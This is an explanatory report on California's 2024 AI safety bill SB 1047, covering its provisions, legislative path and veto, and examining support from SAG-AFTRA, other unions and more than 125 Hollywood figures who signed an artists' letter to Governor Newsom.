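# Hollywood and labor union support for California's SB 1047

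## What would SB 1047 have done, and how do groups endorse a bill in California?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that addressed the risk of the largest AI models helping to cause mass casualties or very large damage, for example through a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was its author. The legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the weeks between, SAG-AFTRA, the US union of about 160,000 screen actors, broadcasters and other performers, urged Newsom to sign it, as did several other unions and more than 125 people from film, television and music.

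In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organisation that helps a legislator draft and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, none of them a Hollywood group or labor union. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a research group that works on severe harm from advanced AI. Encode Justice, now called Encode, is a youth-led group with similar concerns. Economic Security California Action was instead concerned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller firms need.

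### Which models, and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that went to the governor, applied to "covered models", those whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model only if that work took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold every year. The statute set the $100 million minimum, which would have risen only with inflation, so small firms would have stayed outside the law even if the agency had lowered the computing threshold.

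Encode Justice told legislators in a letter that no public model was yet that large. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), their analysis for a June hearing.

Developers had to guard against "critical harms", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
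- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- death, injury or property loss on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count against the developer. The definition did not cover job losses, copyright, or digital replicas, the computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness that had become a main concern of actors.

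### What developers owed

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that outsiders had downloaded. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed this limit because open-source programmers had feared a compulsory kill switch in every model.

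The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it tested for critical harms, what safeguards it used and when it would shut a model down. The protocol would have needed enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Senior staff would have been responsible for compliance. The public would have received a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have requested the full version.

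Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law and requires prudence rather than certainty. A court would judge it by weighing several factors, none decisive alone: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

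Starting in 2026, the bill would have required each developer to undergo an independent audit every year. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have sued for damages and court orders. The heaviest fines would have applied only to violations that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. These fines would have been capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for any later one. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill would have given private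 citizens no new right to sue, although Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had asked for a limited one.

### The parts that bore on workers

The whistleblower section applied to people inside the AI industry. The California Legislature's final text barred a developer or its contractor from using contract terms or retaliation to stop an employee from taking a concern to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the Act's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was too small to count as a covered model and the company had broken no law. "Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess these risks. The text also required each developer to run an anonymous internal reporting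 channel and send monthly updates to anyone who had used it.

That second ground was added in July 2024. California's Labor Code already protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies had argued in an open letter that such protection was too narrow for their field, because many of the risks that worried them broke no existing rule and confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Assembly Judiciary Committee staff quoted the letter in their analysis of the wider wording. The analysis is part of the official record in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page in the nonprofit California newsroom's legislative database. The section would have directly protected an actor or a nurse only if an AI developer employed them.

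CalCompute was a plan for a public cloud computing cluster, inside the University of California if possible, to widen access to computing power for public-interest research and startups. The bill would have created only a 14-person consortium to design the cluster and report to the legislature by the start of 2026. This provision would have taken effect only if a later state budget paid for it.

The enrolled text did mention unions in its rules for the CalCompute consortium. Officials were to choose the consortium's 14 members from five groups, including "representatives of impacted workforce labor organizations". The Secretary of Government Operations would pick eight members, and the leaders of the Senate and the Assembly would pick three each. The phrase "selected from among all of the following" suggests at least one labor member, but the text didn't set a number. The consortium would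 also have had to recommend how CalCompute could give priority to the state's existing public workforce.

This was a late change. In the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in June, the Department of Technology would have hired consultants from national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and the private sector, with no mention of labor. SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, was already on the committee's list of supporters, so it had backed the bill before the text gave unions any role.

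The nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have had the power to approve the state's regulations under the Act, had no seat reserved for labor. Seven seats were for the open-source community, the AI industry, experts on weapons, AI safety and infrastructure security, and two academics. The Senate Rules Committee could fill the other two as it liked. It could have chosen a trade unionist, but the bill barred members from taking instructions from anyone, including a union.

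### From introduction to veto

SB 1047's basic design was in place by its first hearing on 2 April. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for that hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), described safety duties for developers and computing providers, a state oversight body and a public computing cluster. Much of the rest changed, and the dated history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) shows ten rounds of amendment between March and August.

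| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee approves it | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it, with amendments | 11–3 |
| 19 and 22 August | Assembly amends the text | |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
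| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill reaches Newsom | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

The August amendments narrowed the bill the most. They dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications each year, and sent the paperwork to the Attorney General instead. Developers would submit a signed statement rather than a certification under penalty of perjury, and the standard changed from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care". Senate staff wrote that the Assembly's changes "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers". That is a fair summary, although one change tightened the bill by moving the yearly audits up from 2028 to 2026.

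The changes did not win over the bill's opponents. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, opposed it to the end. It and other trade associations argued that the bill regulated a technology instead of its dangerous uses and exposed developers to liability for what other people did with their models. Google, Microsoft, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and dozens of startups also objected for various reasons, and some university researchers feared that the shutdown rule and the cost of compliance would hold back open research.

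In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for regulating models based on their size and cost. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower law covering the same class of models.

### How a group endorses a bill

A group can back a California bill at two points. The first is while the legislature is still voting, when the group can send it a formal position. Committee staff then list the group's name at the end of their analysis of the bill, which members have in front of them at the hearing. Assembly committees put these names under the heading "Registered support / opposition". A position can be conditional. On SB 1047, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, registered as "support if amended" and Google as "oppose unless amended", while Meta was listed only under "concerns".

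The second point comes after both houses have passed the bill. The text is then final and the governor can only accept or reject it, so supporters write to him. Some publish their letters or take them to the press, since a governor weighing a veto may care who will be disappointed. For SB 1047 this stage lasted a month, from the Senate's last vote on 29 August to the veto. SAG-AFTRA's letter came during that month, as did the artists' letter, an open letter that the film, television and music figures published on 24 September.

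The timing affects what an endorsement means. An organisation that registered support in June was backing a draft that included a Frontier Model Division and a perjury penalty, and could still hope to change the wording. One that wrote to Newsom in September was asking him to sign a finished text.

Official lists of supporters leave out letters to the governor because staff compile the lists for legislators, from positions that groups have filed with the legislature. Letters to the governor go to another branch of government after the last vote. According to the record held by CalMatters, Senate staff checked the list of SB 1047's supporters on 28 August, the day before the final vote, and again on 7 October, after the veto, when the Senate could still in theory have overridden it. The same 43 names appear both times, and only one is a union, the District Council of Iron Workers. SAG-AFTRA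 is not on the October list, although it had by then asked Newsom in writing to sign the bill.

Even for the first stage, the lists are less accurate than they look. The October list includes the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce as both a supporter and an opponent. In August, Senate staff wrote that "labor organizations" supported the bill, but their list of supporters included only one union. SEIU California is on the June and July Assembly lists but on neither of the two later Senate lists, while the Iron Workers are missing in June and present in July. The lists therefore show one union in June, two in July and one in August, though nothing in the record suggests that either union had changed its position.

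## Which unions endorsed the bill, and what reasons did they give?

By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its supporters counted five labor organizations as backers. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, is the only one whose reasons are on record. SEIU California told two legislative committees that it supported the bill. The other three appear only on lists of supporters: the Iron Workers' district council, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), and the California Federation of Labor Unions, AFL-CIO (the Labor Federation), the umbrella body of the state's unions.

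| Labor body | First sign of support in 2024 | Form | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers' district council | 2 April | Registered support | None recorded |
| SEIU California | 18 June | Registered support, and brief statements at two hearings | None recorded |
| SAG-AFTRA | 9 September | Letter to Newsom | The risk of disasters, and its members' experience of deepfakes |
| Labor Federation | 29 September | Name in a press release by the bill's sponsors | None recorded |
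| UFCW | 29 September | Name in the same press release | None recorded |

### Support while the legislature was still voting

The District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity was the first union to endorse the bill. It was the only union among the 41 supporters that staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed for the hearing on 2 April. Most of the others were AI safety groups, startups and investors.

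The 38-page staff analysis quotes the three sponsors at length, as well as the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It names the Iron Workers council but includes nothing else from it. The council had endorsed a tougher version of the bill, which set fines as a share of a model's whole development cost, excluding labor. The version that reached Newsom based them on computing cost alone. The council was still on the Senate's list in October, so the later amendments do not seem to have changed its position. Why it took an early interest in AI models is unclear.

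SEIU California was not on the April list, but it was on the Assembly's list by June, and it also sent lobbyists to speak. Kimberly Rosenberger of SEIU spoke last at the 18 June hearing, after the final opponent, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). She told the committee "I'm support" and explained that she was trying to be in two places at once. Two weeks later, Terrence Brennand stated SEIU California's support to the Assembly Judiciary Committee in a single sentence, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

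Neither lobbyist had the chance to give a reason. California committees hear two main witnesses on each side, for about two minutes each, and everyone else may state only a name, an organisation and a position. The sponsors were the main witnesses for SB 1047 at both hearings. SEIU's lack of an explanation in these transcripts is therefore weak evidence of how much the union cared.

The transcripts also don't show that the whole national union supported the bill. The Verge, a technology news site, later counted "the nearly 2-million-strong SEIU" among the bill's supporters. That figure is the size of the national organisation, while the Assembly's lists and Brennand's statement refer to the state council.

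No other union spoke for SB 1047 at either Assembly hearing. No union spoke for it at an earlier Senate hearing on 23 April, where the supporters were the bill's three sponsors, along with the Future of Life Institute and the founder of an AI startup (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization*, 2024).

Most unions took no position on SB 1047, though several union lobbyists were at the July hearing and could easily have supported it. Earlier in the hearing, Brennand had withdrawn SEIU's opposition to a bill about the inspector general of the Bay Area's rail system, and a lobbyist for the Amalgamated Transit Union did the same. Just before SB 1047 came up, a lobbyist for electrical and sheet metal workers opposed another of Wiener's bills, on the companies that manage prescription drug benefits. Of these unions, only SEIU supported SB 1047. No union testified against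 it at the April or June hearings either.

### SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom

Variety reported that SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while SB 1047 was in the legislature. The union was working on two other California bills, AB 2602 and AB 1836, which regulated digital replicas of living and dead performers. Both passed in late August, within days of SB 1047. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, called AB 2602 "one of our top legislative priorities", the Los Angeles Times reported in *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). In its statement on AB 1836, SAG-AFTRA described both bills, but not SB 1047, as legislative priorities.

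SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill on 9 September, the day it reached Newsom, in a letter from Shane Gusman, the union's lobbyist in Sacramento. The union appealed for support on X the next day. On 11 September, The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* made the letter public, along with letters from the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women.

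Gusman wrote that the bill would require developers to test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the development of a biological weapon. Both examples come from the bill's definition of critical harms. Neither relates to film or television, and a reader who saw only this part of the letter could have thought an AI safety group wrote it.

Gusman said that "SAG-AFTRA knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" and cited two from the union's own experience: people had used AI to make fake nude and pornographic images of its members, and others had stolen performers' likenesses. SB 1047 covered neither, since it dealt only with harm on the scale of a disaster.

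He concluded that policymakers had a responsibility to protect the union's members and the public, and that "SB 1047 is a measured first step to get us there."

This argument has a gap, because deepfake pornography is a reason to regulate deepfakes but not necessarily the models most likely to help someone build a weapon. One possible reading is that "first step" referred to sequence, and that once California had begun to hold AI developers responsible for the worst harms, it could go on to address the harms performers already suffered. Another is that the deepfakes were evidence about the technology and the industry. Performers had seen AI do damage before any law was ready for it, so they had reason to believe people who predicted worse.

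After the veto, Jeffrey Bennett, SAG-AFTRA's general counsel, told Variety that the union's endorsement came from having "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI". He did not suggest that the bill would have helped with digital replicas. He liked it because it was narrow, calling it "the one bill that targets only the incredibly powerful expensive systems" that could cause a mass disaster, and asked, "Why not regulate at that level?"

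The National Organization for Women made a different case from SAG-AFTRA's in the same week. Its president, Christian Nunes, relied on experts' warnings about AI and added that the dangers would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women. SAG-AFTRA could speak from experience, but about a different kind of harm, and it had no more expertise on biological weapons or power grids than any other group outside the field.

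The word "measured" was useful in September 2024, when Google, Meta and OpenAI had written letters against the bill and opponents were warning that AI companies would leave California and the United States would lose its lead to China. Gusman was telling a governor who worried about innovation that a union with no stake in the AI industry found the bill moderate. Bennett similarly called the bill's requirements "sensible, basic safety protocols".

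The SAG-AFTRA passages that The Verge and Variety quoted or summarised don't mention job losses or argue that checks on AI developers would help actors keep their work, even though the union had struck in 2023 partly over AI. According to Variety, this was the first time SAG-AFTRA had taken a position on AI risks outside entertainment.

A lobbyist wrote the letter, but SAG-AFTRA's elected leaders also supported the bill. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action offered reporters interviews with Joely Fisher, the union's secretary-treasurer, and national board members Frances Fisher, Sean Astin and Jason George (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). The union's president, Fran Drescher, had signed the artists' letter.

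SAG-AFTRA made the same argument after losing. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times, in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), that "the dangers of AI are already being experienced", and that regulation was urgent to avoid "inevitable catastrophes that come with unchecked tech". Gusman's letter had presented the bill as protection against disasters that might happen, but the spokesperson now described catastrophe as certain unless the state acted.

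### The voice actors' joint letter

A second performers' group, the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), asked Newsom to sign the bill on 19 September, ten days after SAG-AFTRA wrote to him. NAVA is a professional association, not a union. Its letter, posted on its website (NAVA, 2024), opens on behalf of "the undersigned organizations". The two signatories were Tim Friedlander, NAVA's president, and Evelina Ayrapetyan, a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group.

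Friedlander and Ayrapetyan asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which required AI developers to publish information about their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted work. They wrote that the two bills would create duties of transparency and accountability and regulate the safe development and use of AI.

They also argued that the technology industry had shown an "inability to self-regulate" and that public trust in AI had fallen from 50% to 35% in the United States. They rejected the idea that a state must choose between regulation and innovation, and pointed out that both bills were already the product of negotiation and compromise. SB 1047 had gone through ten rounds of amendment.

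The letter comes closest to the signatories' own trade when it mentions a fake campaign advertisement in which AI imitated Vice President Kamala Harris's voice. Newsom had promised to outlaw such advertisements and had just signed a bill against election deepfakes. Friedlander and Ayrapetyan praised him for keeping his word, but they presented the advertisement as a threat to democracy and did not mention voice actors. The letter also does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass casualties.

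The letter is weaker evidence than SAG-AFTRA's that performers had come to worry about catastrophic AI risk. Its signatories wanted rules for AI companies and asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013. He signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047.

### The Labor Federation and its own priorities

The evidence that the Labor Federation endorsed the bill is one line in the sponsors' veto-day press release, which lists it in the coalition alongside SAG-AFTRA, SEIU, the Iron Workers and the UFCW. The sponsors did not say when the Federation or the UFCW had endorsed the bill, in what form, or why. Neither group was on the legislature's lists of supporters, so the two may have written to Newsom in September, as SAG-AFTRA did.

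The endorsement is probably real. The sponsors had an interest in making the coalition look broad, but the Federation is one of the best-known lobbies in Sacramento and could have embarrassed them by denying it. It is less clear how much effort went into the endorsement. Wiener's statement in the same release is a small hint that it was not much, since he thanked a coalition that ran from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists and did not mention unions.

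The Federation's list of priority bills for 2024 gives a better idea of where its effort went. It had nine bills to support and one to oppose, a measure that would have given hospitals more time to meet earthquake standards. SB 1047 was not among them. Four of the nine dealt with AI or automation:

- AB 2286 required a human safety operator in driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Federation sponsored it with the Teamsters and SMART, a union of sheet metal and transport workers.
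- AB 2602, the digital replica bill, required a union or a lawyer to represent workers before they signed away the use of their digital likeness. The other sponsor was SAG-AFTRA.
- SB 1220 banned the replacement of workers by AI in call centers for public benefits such as food aid and Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people on low incomes. The other sponsor was SEIU.
- SB 1446 set staffing rules for grocery and drug stores, which would also have had to give notice before bringing in technology that eliminated, automated or monitored their workers' main tasks. The other sponsor was the UFCW.

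Each of these bills protected a specific group of workers from a particular use of technology. The only occupational group SB 1047 protected was people who worked on AI itself, through its whistleblower section. Three of the unions that the sponsors named as supporters of SB 1047 (SAG-AFTRA, SEIU and the UFCW) each had a technology bill of their own on this list, and they probably spent more time on it than on SB 1047.

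The Federation sponsored all nine bills with one or more unions, so the list shows what it had helped to draft and promote. A bill from AI safety groups, like SB 1047, was unlikely to appear there even if the Federation was happy to see it pass. The absence of SB 1047 shows that labor did not sponsor it, but not whether the Federation supported it.

Lorena Gonzalez, the Federation's leader, criticized Newsom's attitude to technology in the Los Angeles Times article on the veto, but the article doesn't quote her on SB 1047 or catastrophic risk. "His favorite word is 'innovation,'" she said, adding that he seemed to think even smart regulation would slow it down. She wanted him to explore how the state could support and empower working people as technology changed. She had already called him "enamored" with tech because of a deal between Google and newspaper publishers that left out journalists'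 unions, and she and the Teamsters had been fighting him over driverless trucks.

Newsom's veto of the 2024 truck bill became public on 28 September, one day before he vetoed SB 1047. The Teamsters responded with a statement about good jobs, safe streets and "a handful of billionaires in the tech industry". The article that reported this statement quotes only one union on SB 1047, SAG-AFTRA.

### Writers, directors and stage crews

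After the veto, Variety reported that the other Hollywood unions "did not get involved" and that the entertainment companies did not either. Those unions include the Writers Guild of America, the Directors Guild of America and IATSE, which represents stage and film crews. None of the three was among the unions the sponsors named on 29 September.

These unions had supported other bills on AI. In May 2024, officials from all three attended an event where SAG-AFTRA announced a joint push for labor protections in New York (SAG-AFTRA, 2024): Sam Wheeler, executive director of the Writers Guild's eastern branch; Laura Belsey, a national vice president of the Directors Guild; and Wade Tyree of IATSE. The president of a Teamsters local for theatrical drivers also attended. The bills they supported covered contracts for digital replicas, the loss of film and television jobs to AI, and the undisclosed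 use of synthetic performers in advertisements. According to Variety, the Hollywood unions had also backed a bill in Congress by Representative Adam Schiff of California that would require AI developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works.

The other Hollywood unions joined SAG-AFTRA on bills about contracts, jobs or copyright, but not on SB 1047, which concerned mass casualties. The simplest explanation is that they saw the bill as outside their business. Variety noted that it addressed only frontier models that did not yet exist. But the unions gave no explanation, and their silence is not evidence that they disliked the bill. Some prominent writers and directors, including Shonda Rhimes, Judd Apatow and Rian Johnson, supported it individually by signing the artists' letter.

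## What did the Hollywood letter say, and who was behind it?

More than 125 actors, directors, producers, musicians and other entertainment figures published the artists' letter on 24 September 2024, six days before Newsom's deadline to sign or veto SB 1047. They posted it on a dedicated website under the name Artists 4 Safe AI. According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, the letter was part of the first organised celebrity effort to promote AI rules that went beyond the entertainment industry's own interests.

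### Thanks for two laws and a request for a third

The signatories told Newsom they were "genuinely grateful" for AB 2602 and AB 1836, the digital replica bills he had signed a week earlier at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles. A photograph that SAG-AFTRA published shows him there with union president Fran Drescher, secretary-treasurer Joely Fisher, and chief negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland. All three later signed the artists' letter.

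A person in contact with the bill's celebrity supporters told The Verge that some privately felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected he had signed the replica bills with great fanfare so people would think he had dealt with AI, and would then veto the "big one". Others still trusted him to sign it. The letter's thanks were probably sincere for many signatories and tactical for some.

SB 1047, they continued, "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." The first half is correct, since none of the bill's critical harms was specific to performers, and actors would have benefited only as members of the public. The sentence also addressed the obvious suspicion that Hollywood had returned a week later to ask for another favour for itself.

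The word "everyone" is fair if the subject is disasters. The California Legislature defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state, and an attack on those would hurt people in any occupation. But the bill covered only disasters, and only those involving models above its size and cost thresholds. It did not protect people from most of the harm AI was already causing in 2024, such as fraud or deepfake pornography.

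### Warnings from AI company employees

The artists wrote that serious dangers from AI had once belonged to science fiction, "but not anymore". To support this, they cited an open letter in favor of SB 1047 from people who had worked on the technology, rather than asking Newsom to take actors' word for it.

Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and similar companies had signed a statement supporting the bill. They published it on 9 September, the day SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom. The signers warned that the strongest models could soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their statement was separate from the June letter in which AI workers had asked for stronger whistleblower protection.

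Both examples match the bill, although the bill required more serious harm than the employees' wording suggests. Easier access to a biological weapon would not have been a critical harm unless it led to harm on the scale of a disaster. Neither example involves a model doing the damage itself with little human oversight, which is the kind of critical harm that most resembles a film plot.

The artists also made a stronger claim than the people they cited. Their "not anymore" sounds as if the danger had already arrived, but the employees wrote "may soon", and the legislature's findings said that future AI "may also have the potential" to create such threats if people did not control it properly. More charitably, the artists may have meant only that serious people now worried about the danger, which was true.

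The employees' letter was good evidence for this. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked at Google, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites a San Francisco Standard count of 37 signers who worked at companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Nearly a third of the signers were therefore contradicting their current employer. They knew the technology and had something to lose, whereas the artists could draw attention to the bill but couldn't add evidence about the risk.

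In a passage quoted by Deadline, a Hollywood trade publication, the artists wrote that SB 1047 "would implement the safeguards these industry insiders are asking for". The employees had said it was feasible and appropriate for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place, both of which the bill required.

The claim is accurate but leaves out a lot. Each developer, rather than the state, would have chosen its safeguards by writing its own protocol. The bill also went well beyond the employees' two points, with yearly audits, a shutdown capability, incident reports within 72 hours, and fines.

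### Billionaires, experts and politicians

The letter contrasted "the billionaire opponents of SB 1047", who dismissed the danger as fantastical, with many of the industry's "leading engineers, academics and policymakers". This was a simplification. Elon Musk, one of the richest people in the world, supported the bill, and its opponents included startups and university researchers as well as Meta and OpenAI.

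The claim about academics is easy to support. In August, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, had written to Newsom and the legislature's leaders with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described severe risks from the next generation of AI and called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

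Policymakers were more divided. The legislature had passed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) lists three prominent California Democrats in Congress who wanted a veto: Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren. They argued that the bill could stifle innovation and that Congress was already working on AI. None of them matches the letter's description of a billionaire opponent.

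### The appeal to Newsom as a politician

The artists told Newsom that the bill had passed both houses with "overwhelming majorities". The final votes were 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Those majorities are overwhelming by most standards, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed to override a veto (two-thirds of its 80 members), so an override was not assured.

They also wrote that 77% of Californians approved of the bill. The bill's sponsors used the same figure, and on their campaign website they put support among all Americans at 80%. Few poll respondents would have read a bill about training runs and safety protocols, so these numbers mostly measure what people thought of the pollster's description. They are decent evidence that Californians liked the idea of safety rules for large AI models, but weaker evidence that they wanted this bill.

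The signatories wrote that California could set a "practical and positive example" for the United States and the rest of the world, according to MLex's *California AI safety bill should be signed, actors, filmmakers, music artists tell* (2024). The Verge called the bill a de facto national regulation because it would have applied to any company that trained a large enough model and did business in California.

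In the letter's most personal passage, the artists told Newsom "We are your supporters" and "We voted for you." The second claim can't have been true of all of them, since by their own account only "most" lived in California. They wanted to go on believing that he would defend the welfare of the whole public and not only that of "a few Silicon Valley giants". The letter politely implied that he would lose some of their goodwill if he vetoed the bill, and several signatories had backed his campaigns.

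### Who signed

News reports named at least 26 of the signatories, about two-thirds of them actors. Reporters picked the most famous names, so the table shows the mix of occupations but not the exact proportions in the full list.

| Main occupation | Signatories named in the press |
|---|---|
| Actors (18) | Mahershala Ali, Sean Astin, Alec Baldwin, Connie Britton, Jessica Chastain, Fran Drescher, Frances Fisher, Joely Fisher, Jane Fonda, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Mark Hamill, Debra Messing, Alyssa Milano, Rosie O'Donnell, Pedro Pascal, Ron Perlman, Mark Ruffalo, Ramy Youssef |
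| Directors, writers and producers (5) | J.J. Abrams, Judd Apatow, Ava DuVernay, Adam McKay, Shonda Rhimes |
| Musicians (2) | Grimes, Diane Warren |
| Union executive (1) | Duncan Crabtree-Ireland |

At least 15 signatories held office in SAG-AFTRA. They were Drescher, Crabtree-Ireland, Joely Fisher and 12 members of the union's national board, including Astin and O'Donnell. That is about one in eight of the original signatories.

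Most signatories were not union officials, and some worked mainly in jobs that SAG-AFTRA does not represent. The Writers Guild and the Directors Guild had stayed out of the debate over SB 1047, so the letter gave writers and directors a way to take part without their guilds.

### Why the counts differ

On the day of the letter, the Los Angeles Times, The Verge and MLex reported more than 125 signatories. *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*, a news story that the National Organization for Women reposted, reported "more than 120 actors and producers". The reporter may have rounded down, left out the musicians or seen an earlier list.

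The larger figure came from the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, who wrote on 29 September that "180+ artists (primarily from Hollywood)" had supported SB 1047. They were describing the whole coalition and did not say that all 180 had signed the letter. More people may have signed after the launch, or the sponsors may have included artists who had backed the bill in other ways, such as by posting videos.

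On the same day, the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) still gave the figure as "more than 125", which remains the best figure for the letter as Newsom first received it. An appeal to supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, also gives the figure of 180, but only by quoting the sponsors' press release.

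### Who wrote the letter and who organised the campaign

One of the signatories wrote the letter, according to the person in contact with the celebrities. The Verge took this as "a sign of genuine enthusiasm". The same person said many supporters had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular sections.

All of this comes from one anonymous source, who seems to have been close to the campaign and had reason to present the artists as independent and well informed. Even if it is all true, it shows only who drafted the text. The source did not say who collected more than 125 names, built the website and told reporters. But the source could describe the mood of many different celebrities, which suggests that someone was coordinating them.

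An essay that two of the signatories, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt, published in TIME after the veto offers a clue to who wrote the artists' letter. *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake* cites the "overwhelming majorities" in both houses, then the 77% poll, and then questions why the governor would refuse to sign. The letter makes the same three points in the same order. The essay also repeats the letter's contrast between people who dismiss the danger as science fiction and the "leading engineers, academics, and policymakers" who don't. One of the two men may have drafted the letter, but it is just as possible that they reused a text they had signed, or that both pieces drew on the same campaign material.

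The sponsors were organising support among people with large audiences. On their campaign website, under the heading *Help spread the word!*, they asked "creators and influencers" to post a short video calling on Newsom to sign, and to tell other influencers about the campaign. They said thirty seconds would be enough and offered custom talking points, a draft script and feedback. They wrote that Newsom had two weeks left, which dates the appeal to mid-September, about a week before the letter.

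This shows that the sponsors prompted some of the online support, or at least tried to, but not that they wrote the letter or that any particular actor read from a script. They were working with several of the best-known supporters by the day of the veto, when they were offering reporters interviews with Ruffalo as well as with Astin and other SAG-AFTRA leaders.

The evidence fits a campaign in which professional advocates supplied facts and contacts to people already inclined to agree with them. Most celebrity letters come about this way. This doesn't make the 125 signatories insincere, but it does mean they didn't all assess AI risk independently.

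### The videos and Sean Astin's letter

At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support of SB 1047 before the letter came out. Performers who published videos or posts included Ruffalo, Gordon-Levitt, Astin, Milano, the actor Piper Perabo and the comedian Adam Conover, a critic of AI hype. Some of the letter's signers had therefore already spoken up, although the sponsors' appeal may have prompted their posts.

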